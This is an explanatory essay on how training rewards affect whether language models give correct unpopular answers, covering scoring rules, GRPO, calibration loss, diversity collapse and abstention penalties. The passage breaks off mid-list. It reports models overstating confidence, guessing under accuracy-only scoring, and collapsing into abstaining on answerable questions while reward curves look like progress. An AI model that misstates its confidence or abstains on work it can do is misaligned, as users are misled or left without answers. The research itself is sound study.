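# Rewarding correct unpopular answers without training models to be reckless contrarians

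## The problem and the tools needed to state it

Large language models are programs that answer questions by producing text one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers train them first on a vast quantity of human writing and then on feedback about their answers. A model trained this way tends to give the answer that people usually give, which is right for most questions. When it is wrong, a correct answer is much more valuable than another repetition of the error. Developers could reward the model more during training for correct answers that few others give, but it may then learn to disagree without learning when it should.

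The *consensus* is the answer, or the probability, that a stated group favours. The group can be people, a market, or repeated samples from one model. A *credence* is the probability that a person or model gives to an answer being correct after weighing the evidence. *Reckless contrarianism* means departing from the consensus more often, or more confidently, than one's evidence supports. The following case shows that a reckless contrarian can be right on a given question.

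### Copernicus in 1543

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from a research fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic, imagines a chatbot called LatGPT in 1543. A user asks it whether Copernicus is right that the earth goes round the sun, and the post sketches three replies. In the first, the model's reasoning favours Copernicus, but the user is a clergyman who might get angry, so the model tells him the theory is false. In the second, the model reasons that the theory contradicts the Pope, concludes that it is false, and says so; the post calls this honest but not truth-seeking. In the third, the model treats astronomical observations as a better source than the Pope and replies that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts new observations.

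LatGPT would actually have had no papal ruling to repeat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolaus Copernicus* (2004), Pope Clement VII liked a talk on the theory enough to give the speaker a rare manuscript, and the Catholic Church still had no official position in 1600. The consensus that mattered was among astronomers, since most of those able to follow Copernicus's mathematics used it to compute where the planets would appear but did not accept that the earth moves. *Copernicus' First Friends* (Tredwell and Barker, 2004) looks for people who believed the sun-centred system was physically real, starting from a historian's list of the ten known cases before 1600.

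The ten had reasons for their view. Planets sometimes seem to stop and move backwards against the stars, at times that depend on the sun's position. Ptolemy's earth-centred system, the standard one since antiquity, had to assume this link. Copernicus could explain it by the earth's motion, and in a 1588 letter Christoph Rothmann, a court astronomer at Kassel, gave that as why he sided with Copernicus.

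But the majority had reasons too. Planetary tables computed from Copernicus's models were hardly more accurate than the old ones. And if the earth travels round the sun, the stars should appear to shift a little over the year, but nobody could see this effect, called annual parallax. Copernicus said the stars were too far away for it to be visible. Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, reconstructs the objection that Tycho, the best observer of the age, raised to that reply some decades later. Tycho measured the apparent width of a typical bright star as a fifteenth of the moon's. For his instruments to miss the shift, the stars had to be almost 7,000 times as far away as the sun, and a star that looked so wide from that distance had to be hundreds of times wider than the sun. Rothmann answered that God could make stars as large as he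 liked. The right answer was that the visible discs are an optical illusion, which some astronomers had accepted by the early eighteenth century. Astronomers did not detect parallax until the nineteenth.

LatGPT should have given the theory more credence than a following of ten people would suggest, but much less than certainty. If it had called the theory false because astronomers did, it would have repeated the consensus against the evidence. If it had flatly announced that the earth moves, it would have been correct but reckless, since a model with that habit would have backed many other odd theories on equally thin evidence. According to the post, a model cannot challenge its own beliefs "indiscriminately", so the question is when it should.

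An examiner who marks only the final answer would give the Rothmann of 1588 full marks and Tycho none, although Tycho had the better argument about the stars. A single question cannot separate judgement from luck, so any reward for unpopular answers has to be shown to work over many questions, including those on which the majority was right.

### A running example, and three meanings of "low-prior"

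We can compare rewards numerically using an invented question with two possible answers, A and B. Of the people asked, 90% answer A and 10% answer B. After weighing the evidence, a model has a credence in B of either 0.3 or 0.6.

If the model's credence in B is 0.6, it should answer B. If its credence is 0.3, it should answer A when it must choose, but 0.3 is still three times the share of people who believe B, which matters to anyone deciding whether to examine B more closely. A model that copies the majority answers A at 0.6, or reports 10% confidence in B at 0.3. A reckless contrarian answers B at 0.3, or reports 95% confidence in B at 0.6.

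We can call an answer like B "low-prior", meaning that it had a low probability before anyone weighed the evidence on this particular question. It matters whose probability this is, but the term doesn't specify.

Heliocentrism in 1543 was unpopular among people. One can measure unpopularity with a survey or a market price.

An answer can also be improbable by base rates, meaning that what it claims seldom happens. Suppose one person in a thousand has some disease, and a test flags everyone who has it along with 5% of those who do not. Only about 2% of the people it flags are ill. If most respondents nonetheless say that a flagged patient is ill, the base rate favors the unpopular answer, "probably healthy".

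Finally, an answer can be one that the model itself rarely produces. The model can be treated as a *policy*, a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. If an answer turns up only twice when the model is asked the same question a hundred times, it has low probability under the policy. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) concerns this sense, which need not involve disagreement. A correct proof may be rare among a model's attempts because it is long and fiddly, even when mathematicians agree that the theorem is true.

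A scheme built for one of these meanings can fail on another. Suppose the model with credence 0.6 gives answer B in 70 of 100 samples. A bonus for answers that are rare among its own samples would go to A, which nine in ten people already give. A reward for beating the crowd would favour B here, but it can't be applied to a new theorem that nobody has been polled about. A rule that requires strong evidence for events with low base rates sensibly guards against wild forecasts, but it would have been little use in judging Copernicus, since nobody had a base rate for arrangements of the heavens.

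### Credence, calibration and scoring rules

A trainer who wants a model to report its credence needs a way to check the report. One check is *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. About 30% of the answers to which a model attaches 0.3 should be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a common measure of the mismatch. It sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

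A model can easily be calibrated without learning when to trust a minority answer. Suppose that, on questions like the running example, the 10% minority is right one time in ten. A model that assigns B a probability of 10% on every such question is perfectly calibrated, even though it assigns the same probability when the minority is right as when it is wrong.

A *scoring rule* is more demanding. It takes a stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not, and returns a score. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true credence, and *strictly proper* if every other statement does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The two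 rules in widest use are:

- Brier score: (p − y)². Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 1.
- Log score: the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so ln p if y = 1 and ln(1 − p) if y = 0. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0.

Some authors put a minus sign in front of the log score so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. Both rules are strictly proper and have long been used. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

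Why does honesty pay under the Brier score? Let c be the forecaster's true credence and p the number they state. With probability c the answer is correct and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − c it is wrong and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the question is. The other term is the squared distance between what they say and what they think, and it is zero only when p = c.

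Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. Take the plain gap between p and y, without the square. Its expected value is c + p(1 − 2c), a straight line in p, so a forecaster with c below one half does best by stating 0, and one with c above one half by stating 1. The plain gap pays people to exaggerate. Here is what a model with credence 0.3 in B can expect from various statements:

| Stated probability of B | Plain gap (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
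|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |
| 0.1 (the crowd's share) | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.30 | −0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −3.23 |

The honest row scores best under both proper rules. The crowd's opinion plays no part in the calculation, so copying the crowd's 10% scores worse only because 10% differs from the model's own estimate. The rules differ most in how they penalize extreme confidence. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the log score's penalty, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out, is infinite for a forecaster who is certain and wrong.

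### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

We use scoring rules to grade a forecaster. To change a model's behaviour, developers use reinforcement learning. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reduce the method for language models to four steps: draw some questions, have the model generate responses, have something outside the model label them good or bad, and adjust the model based on the labels. The source of the labels is called the *verifier*, and it may be an answer key, a program that checks proofs, or another model. The training can be no better than the labels, and an answer key written by Wittenberg's professors of astronomy in 1550 would have marked heliocentrism wrong.

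A popular version of the recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Researchers were still taking it apart in 2026, for instance in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). It works like this:

1. Take one question and sample a group of responses from the current policy. DeepSeek used 64 per question.
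2. Have the verifier score each response. In the simplest case a correct response gets 1 and any other gets 0.
3. Convert each score into an *advantage*: subtract the average score of the group, then divide by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

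If 16 of the 64 responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 4 are correct, the advantages become 3.87 and −0.26. A correct response therefore gets a larger advantage on a question the model usually gets wrong. But all correct responses in a group get the same advantage, however common or unusual each one is, and what most people believe has no effect on it.

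When every response in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, that question provides no learning signal. This limits how well a model can learn answers it rarely samples. If a model finds the correct answer once in a hundred tries, a group of 64 responses has about a 53% chance of containing no correct answer. At one in a thousand, the chance is about 94%. Davis and Recht make the more general point that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no refinement of the algorithm will help.

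### What a plain 1-or-0 reward pays

Apply the simplest reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, to the running example. A model with credence c in B expects to earn c by answering B and 1 − c by answering A. B is the better choice exactly when c is above 0.5. At 0.3, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. At 0.6, B earns 0.6 and A earns 0.4. (The threshold of one half comes from there being two answers. With five, the model should pick whichever is most probable, and that might have a credence of only 0.3.)

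This is the right threshold for a forced choice, and that is one merit of the plain reward. The reward has no built-in bias towards the popular answer. A correct B earns 1, the same as a correct A, even though nine people in ten may not know that B is correct.

The incentive to look for such news is weak, though. If the consensus is right on 80 of 100 questions, a model that always repeats it scores 80. A model that dissents on ten of the questions and is right on five of those also scores 80, because the five answers it found that most people missed are offset by five new errors. The model scores higher than the consensus only when more than half of its dissents are right.

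The reward does not depend on the model's confidence. A wrong B earns zero whether the model offers it as a hunch or as a certainty, and Damani and colleagues add that declining to answer also earns zero, so a guess can only help. A model that matched its credence of 0.3 in B by giving that answer in 30% of its samples would earn 0.58 on average, against 0.7 for answering A every time. The reward thus pushes the policy towards one answer, and how often the model gives an answer stops being a guide to how probable that answer is. This is one way training can spoil calibration.

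Suppose a developer wants more discoveries and gives 3 points rather than 1 for a correct answer that most people reject. B then has the higher expected score whenever 3c exceeds 1 − c, which means whenever c is above 0.25. At a credence of 0.3, the expected score is 0.9 for B and 0.7 for A, so training steers the model to B, and it is wrong seven times in ten.

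## What fine-tuning does to confidence and to minority answers

By the time a developer adds extra reward for unpopular answers, ordinary fine-tuning has usually made the model more confident and reduced the number of different answers it gives. Either change can suppress a correct minority answer, and extra confidence can also make a wrong one sound certain.

Training on human writing alone produces a *base model*. Developers then fine-tune it, often in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and the model learns from these choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a reward model that learns to predict the choices, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs directly. The third stage is reinforcement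 learning with a verifier. Below, a "tuned" model is one that has gone through at least one of these stages.

### Confidence before and after tuning

The standard example is GPT-4. According to *GPT-4*, OpenAI's 2023 page introducing the model, the base version was highly calibrated and later training made it less so. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from less than 1 percentage point to about 7.

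*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why base models are calibrated. They are trained to predict the next token under the log score, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a base model gives its top answer 70% probability on each of many questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. It could improve its score by moving some probability to other answers, so long training should have removed the gap. A 1-or-0 reward would not correct this gap, because it ignores confidence.

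To test this, the researchers sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models from four families were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not. The theory also predicts the result for step-by-step reasoning, since a model can correct its confidence only if it can estimate in advance how likely it is to reach each answer.

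Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident, and GRPO made it somewhat more so.

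Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Asking the questions in chat format, as ordinary users do, added another 2.7 points of error. The increase in error varied a lot between models. It rose from 6 points to 11 for the largest Llama model and from 6 to 42 for the smallest Gemma model.

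Those figures come from the probabilities the models gave to the answer options. Confidence that a model states in words can behave differently. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three small models on three sets of questions before and after tuning. Calibration of the answer probabilities got worse in all nine comparisons, but calibration of stated confidence improved in six. Llama 3.1 8B got 82.2% of an easy science test right both before and after tuning, while its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. The base model had been underconfident, and tuning cut its calibration error from 33 points to 8.5.

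Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, found that stated confidence also got worse. A likely reason is that they asked about every option, including the wrong ones, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen. If tuning raises stated confidence across the board, it will help on answers that are mostly right and hurt on answers that are mostly wrong, as unpopular answers are.

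Evidence on the strongest models is thin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the published reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task about guessing an author's age. For five of the six, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Without the base models for comparison, we cannot attribute this to fine-tuning.

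### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a tuned model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed the model a question with a candidate answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On MMLU, confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared in the model's turn, with the gap depending on how they asked. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points.

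The researchers inserted all four options in turn, so the model had not chosen most of the answers that appeared under its name. Labeling an answer as the model's own was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. Only one option could be right, so the models' stated confidence in the four should have summed to 100%. Instead it summed to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as their own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, would have produced the opposite difference.

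In the running example, if the bias adds 18 points (the average when the researchers asked for a percentage), a model with a credence of 0.3 in B answers A and reports 88% confidence instead of 70%. That leaves 12% for B, almost the same as the crowd's 10%, so the report loses nearly everything the model had learned from the evidence about B. If its credence in B is 0.6, it answers B and reports 78% confidence instead of 60%, so a modest dissent becomes a bold one. In both cases, the bias worsens the expected Brier score by 0.18², or about 0.03.

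An easy remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's and then ask the model for its confidence in that answer. On MMLU this lowered calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, though for the 70-billion-parameter Llama two of the three ways of asking showed no significant difference.

### How many answers survive

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) directly measured how varied a model's answers are. They took Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, and sampled 16 outputs for every prompt in 15 tasks. A separate program turned each output into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they measured diversity as the average distance between these lists. The tuned chat version kept 34% of the base model's diversity, and the version trained to reason before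 answering kept 38%.

In story writing, tuning helps someone who wants one good story but hurts someone who wants 16 different ideas. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and after tuning that figure was about 2.6. The reasoning version used a more varied vocabulary than the base model, so anyone who counted distinct words would have thought diversity had gone up.

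Preference training was not always the main cause. These are the losses at each stage, as a share of the base model's diversity:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Chat | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues think the reasoning version lost so much so early because it had learned from examples written by just two other models. It had little left to lose by the time it reached DPO, the preference stage. The chat version learned from a wider range of sources and lost more at that stage.

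Some of the lost variety was only among wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs alone. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, which means most of it was a loss of variety among correct answers. The figure was about 60% on mathematics and below 10% on one coding test. For school mathematics, the gain in accuracy seems worth the lost variety. The base model got 56% of problems right per attempt and gained 24 points when the researchers took the most common of its 16 answers. The reasoning model got 93% right on a single attempt and gained only 0.4 points from this method, since its 16 answers were nearly always the same.

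The trade-off looks worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions where a popular misconception is a tempting wrong answer. The reasoning version lost 79% of the base model's diversity there. Voting among 16 samples gave worse results than using a single answer, because the most common answer was often the misconception. This happened with every model tested, so tuning cannot be the whole explanation. But a model with less diverse answers produces fewer dissenting samples that could reveal the truth.

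### Ten traders with one opinion

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) also uses TruthfulQA. In a prediction market, people buy shares in possible outcomes, and the price of an outcome serves as the market's probability for it. The usual argument for trusting the price is that traders make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Begin and colleagues asked whether the mistakes still cancel out when the traders are language models.

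They set up ten agents, all running the same tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each question offered one correct answer and one incorrect answer. The market worked like this:

1. Each agent starts with $100 and keeps its winnings and losses over 50 questions.
2. The agents take turns in random order, for three rounds per question. An agent sees the current prices, picks an answer and states its confidence.
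3. If its confidence exceeds the price of that answer, it buys. The share of its money that it spends equals the difference, up to 95%. At a price of 0.50, an agent that says 0.95 spends 45% of what it has.
4. An automated market maker raises the price of whatever the agents buy.

The ten-agent market did no better than a single agent without a market, getting 67.6% of the questions right compared with 70.2%. It may not have done worse either, since the margin of error on its score was about 5 points and two further runs gave 68.0% and 70.4%. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents scored between 66% and 70%.

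The agents gained nothing because they were wrong on the same questions. Begin and colleagues marked each agent right or wrong on every question and computed the correlation between pairs of agents, which came to 0.70. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters. If each of N forecasters has an error with variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average error has variance v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Independent forecasters numbering N_eff would have an average error with variance v/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives

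N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, N_eff is about 1.4. Adding agents hardly helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4.

The researchers compared models before and after DPO to find out where the correlation came from. The cleanest comparison uses Tulu 3, a family of open models from the research institute AllenAI. The effective numbers below come from the formula for a group of ten.

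| Model | Training | Error correlation | Effective number out of ten | Accuracy of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.56 | 1.7 | 64.4% |
| Tulu 3, 8B | The same, then DPO | 0.80 | 1.2 | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 1.9 | 67.9% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | The same, then DPO | 0.75 | 1.3 | 78.1% |

Error correlation rose more in a model pair from Princeton, from 0.18 to 0.64, which is equivalent to going from 3.8 effective forecasters to 1.5. But the Princeton model was right only 54% of the time before DPO, and models that are close to guessing have nearly uncorrelated errors whatever their training. A final stage of reinforcement learning with a verifier raised the smaller Tulu model's error correlation by 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

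The experiment is good evidence that DPO makes copies of a model agree more. It is weaker evidence that DPO makes markets less accurate, because Begin and colleagues report no market accuracy for the models before DPO. At 70B, one agent after DPO was ten points more accurate than one agent before it. A group of ten worth only 1.9 independent forecasters would probably not have made up that difference. (With two independent voters and a coin toss to settle ties, the majority is exactly as accurate as one voter.)

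High correlation between errors is also not a fault in itself. Copies of one model differ mainly through random sampling, so their errors are highly correlated when the model gives nearly the same answer to a question every time. Answering that consistently can be the best policy on a forced choice, as it was under the 1-or-0 reward. The correlation becomes a problem when someone polls ten copies and treats their agreement as ten independent pieces of evidence.

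There are other reasons not to apply these numbers to real markets. The models are small by current standards, and the questions have two answers and are about misconceptions, which may raise correlations. The agents follow a rough trading heuristic and don't try to maximize profit or infer what other traders know. They also claimed 90–100% confidence almost regardless of their accuracy, and the trading rule turned that confidence into large bets.

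Getting the agents to disagree more had mixed results. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, lowered the correlation between agents from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. Raising it further lowered the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%. Giving the agents roles such as skeptic or domain expert lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference easily explained by chance. Pairs of agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so even a mixed group of ten would be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters.

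### Why overconfidence and lost diversity are different faults

Overconfidence and lost diversity often appear together, but a model can have either without the other. Suppose the model whose credence in B is 0.3 answers A in all of 100 samples, each time saying it is 70% sure. If it is right on 70% of such questions, it is well calibrated, but it never gives B. When there are only two options, the reader can work out that the other 30% belongs to B, but on an open question, such as what causes a disease, the reader learns only that the answer may be something else.

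Now suppose the model answers A in 70 samples and B in 30, and claims 95% confidence every time. B is easy to find by sampling, but the stated confidence doesn't show how seriously to take it. Someone who asks only once has a 30% chance of getting B with 95% confidence, which is reckless contrarianism. If B has a 30% chance of being correct, the expected Brier score for that answer is 0.63, compared with 0.21 if the model had honestly stated 30%.

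Whether lost diversity counts as overconfidence depends on how confidence is measured. Nakkiran and colleagues measure it as the share of sampled answers that agree, so a model that always answers A is 100% confident, whatever confidence it states. On that measure, lost diversity shows up as overconfidence. When confidence is measured by what the model states, diversity can fall without overconfidence rising. Proskurina and colleagues had their models write several explanations for each answer. After tuning, Qwen's explanations on the science test became more alike while its stated confidence became better calibrated. Llama's explanations on MMLU also became more alike, but its calibration got worse.

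The remedies differ too. Better calibration helps a user judge when to doubt an answer, but it doesn't supply alternatives. Greater diversity does, though somebody still has to recognise the right one. If a model gives B in 30% of its samples, 16 samples will almost certainly include it. If tuning reduces that share to 1%, the chance falls to about 15%. A majority vote would reject B in either case, but a verifier or a careful reader could pick it out if it appeared. GRPO has the same limit with rare correct proofs.

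### When tuning helps, and what can be repaired

Tuning can also teach a model to give the correct unpopular answer. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but OpenAI found that it did much better than GPT-3.5 after RLHF. The tuned model rejected the proverb that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, for example. The same training that made GPT-4 worse at judging its own reliability also made it less likely to repeat popular errors. DPO also raised the larger Tulu model's TruthfulQA score, from 67.9% to 78.1%. Presumably the preferred answers in the training data were more accurate than what people usually write.

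Lost calibration can often be recovered. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a small Qwen3 model that had already been trained with GRPO regained well-calibrated confidence after more supervised fine-tuning, partly on correct solutions it had written itself. More GRPO reduced the calibration error only slightly. Ma and colleagues instead changed the reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B became as accurate as with plain GRPO, and its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

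Such repairs may work partly because the model still has the information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of base models that tracked confidence. Adding this pattern to the activity of the tuned versions shifted their stated confidence accordingly in all three model families tested. Tuning may therefore damage how a model reports its confidence more than the confidence itself. A model that says it is 88% sure of A could still hold a usable estimate of 30% for B.

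Lost diversity is harder to restore. When Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning version of Olmo 3 answer without reasoning first, its accuracy on hard tasks fell and its answers stayed just as uniform. The versions that kept 93% of the base model's diversity had skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They got only 50–61% of the school mathematics problems right on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the reasoning version.

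## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for saying "I don't know"

So far the model has always had to answer. If it may also say "I don't know", developers can penalize wrong answers without penalizing abstentions. This would penalize reckless contrarianism, but the model may also withhold correct answers that most people would have missed, and in training it may stop answering altogether.

Most tests give models no reason to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that only one of ten influential benchmarks gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. The others treat "I don't know" as an error, just as the plain 1-or-0 reward does. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, with 20.6% right to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. But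 o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose printing the scoring rule next to the question and call this an open rubric. The examiner picks a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The penalty is therefore 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75, and 9 when t is 0.9.

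If the model has credence c in an answer, it can expect to earn

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

by giving it. (Over the common denominator 1 − t, the numerator is c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t.) This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer only when its credence is above the threshold.

The same threshold results if a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the first version. Kalai and colleagues used the second version in their main experiment because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure. The threshold is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper. Kalai and colleagues add the step of telling the model the threshold.

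Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received all 4,326 questions, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, with smaller gains for the other two.

They also tested a simple precaution, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this lowered every model's score (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61). With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's score (Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55). A developer would therefore keep the precaution when comparing systems by the open rubric, but not when comparing them by accuracy.

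The models still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

GPT-5-mini's results give a rough idea of how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. When told that errors carried no penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, a little more than o4-mini under the same instruction. Its earlier caution had therefore withheld some correct answers, but it had also prevented nearly ten errors for each one.

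### What happens to answer B

The table gives the expected scores in the running example, where 90% of people answer A. "I don't know" always earns 0.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Answer B, credence in B 0.6 | Answer B, credence in B 0.3 | Answer A, credence in B 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −6.0 | −2.0 |

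If the model's credence in B is 0.6, B is worth giving when t is 0.5 but not when t is 0.75. If its credence in B is 0.3, B is never the best choice. Even when t is 0.25, B's expected score is only 0.07, while A's is 0.6.

Under this rule, as under the plain reward, an answer's popularity doesn't affect its score. A model that repeats a popular misconception gets the same penalty as one that makes an unpopular error. This improves on the triple reward for unpopular answers, which made B the better choice at a credence of 0.3.

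A high threshold can still reduce dissent indirectly. A sensible model treats popular opinion as evidence, so it will usually be less sure of an answer that most people reject. Suppose it is 90% sure when it agrees with the consensus and 60% sure when it disagrees. With t at 0.75, users would never see it disagree with the consensus, although 60% of the dissenting answers it withheld would have been right. LatGPT in 1543 would have had to say "I don't know" about Copernicus at any demanding threshold, because the scoring doesn't allow for answers like "it might be true". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and would like tests that can also handle phrases such as "I would guess".

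### When the penalty becomes a training reward

A model that understands the scoring rule can apply it immediately on a test, but a model trained under that rule learns only from the responses it happens to sample, so it can learn a different strategy.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. They compared the plain 1-or-0 reward with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering.

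| Model and reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama, 1 or 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Llama, 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen, 1 or 0 | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen, 1, 0 or −1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

The penalty worked by its own scoring, which subtracts errors from correct answers. Llama scored 23 points with the penalty, compared with 13 under the plain reward and −17 before training. But Qwen gave only about half as many correct answers as it did before training, and fewer than a third as many as the version trained without a penalty.

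Gao and colleagues trace the loss to groups sampled early in training. When a group contains only errors and abstentions, "I don't know" scores highest, so GRPO makes abstaining more probable. Such groups were common early on, and the models learned to abstain before they learned to find the answers. In some runs they eventually abstained on every question. Learning stops at that point because every response gets the same score.

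Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse this collapse mathematically. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining. The collapse goes like this:

1. Training starts with a model that answers nearly everything, on a set of questions where its average chance of being right is below the threshold. Answering loses points on average, so the updates lower p.
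2. The model has no separate setting for each question. Updates from questions it can't answer also lower p on questions it can.
3. The effect of the reward on p is proportional to p(1 − p). As answers become rare, a question the model could answer correctly exerts less and less upward push.
4. Developers normally rely on the penalty for drifting from the reference model to prevent such extremes. But its pull on p is proportional to p(1 − p) as well, so it fades at the same time.
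5. The average reward climbs from below zero towards zero, and the training chart looks like progress.

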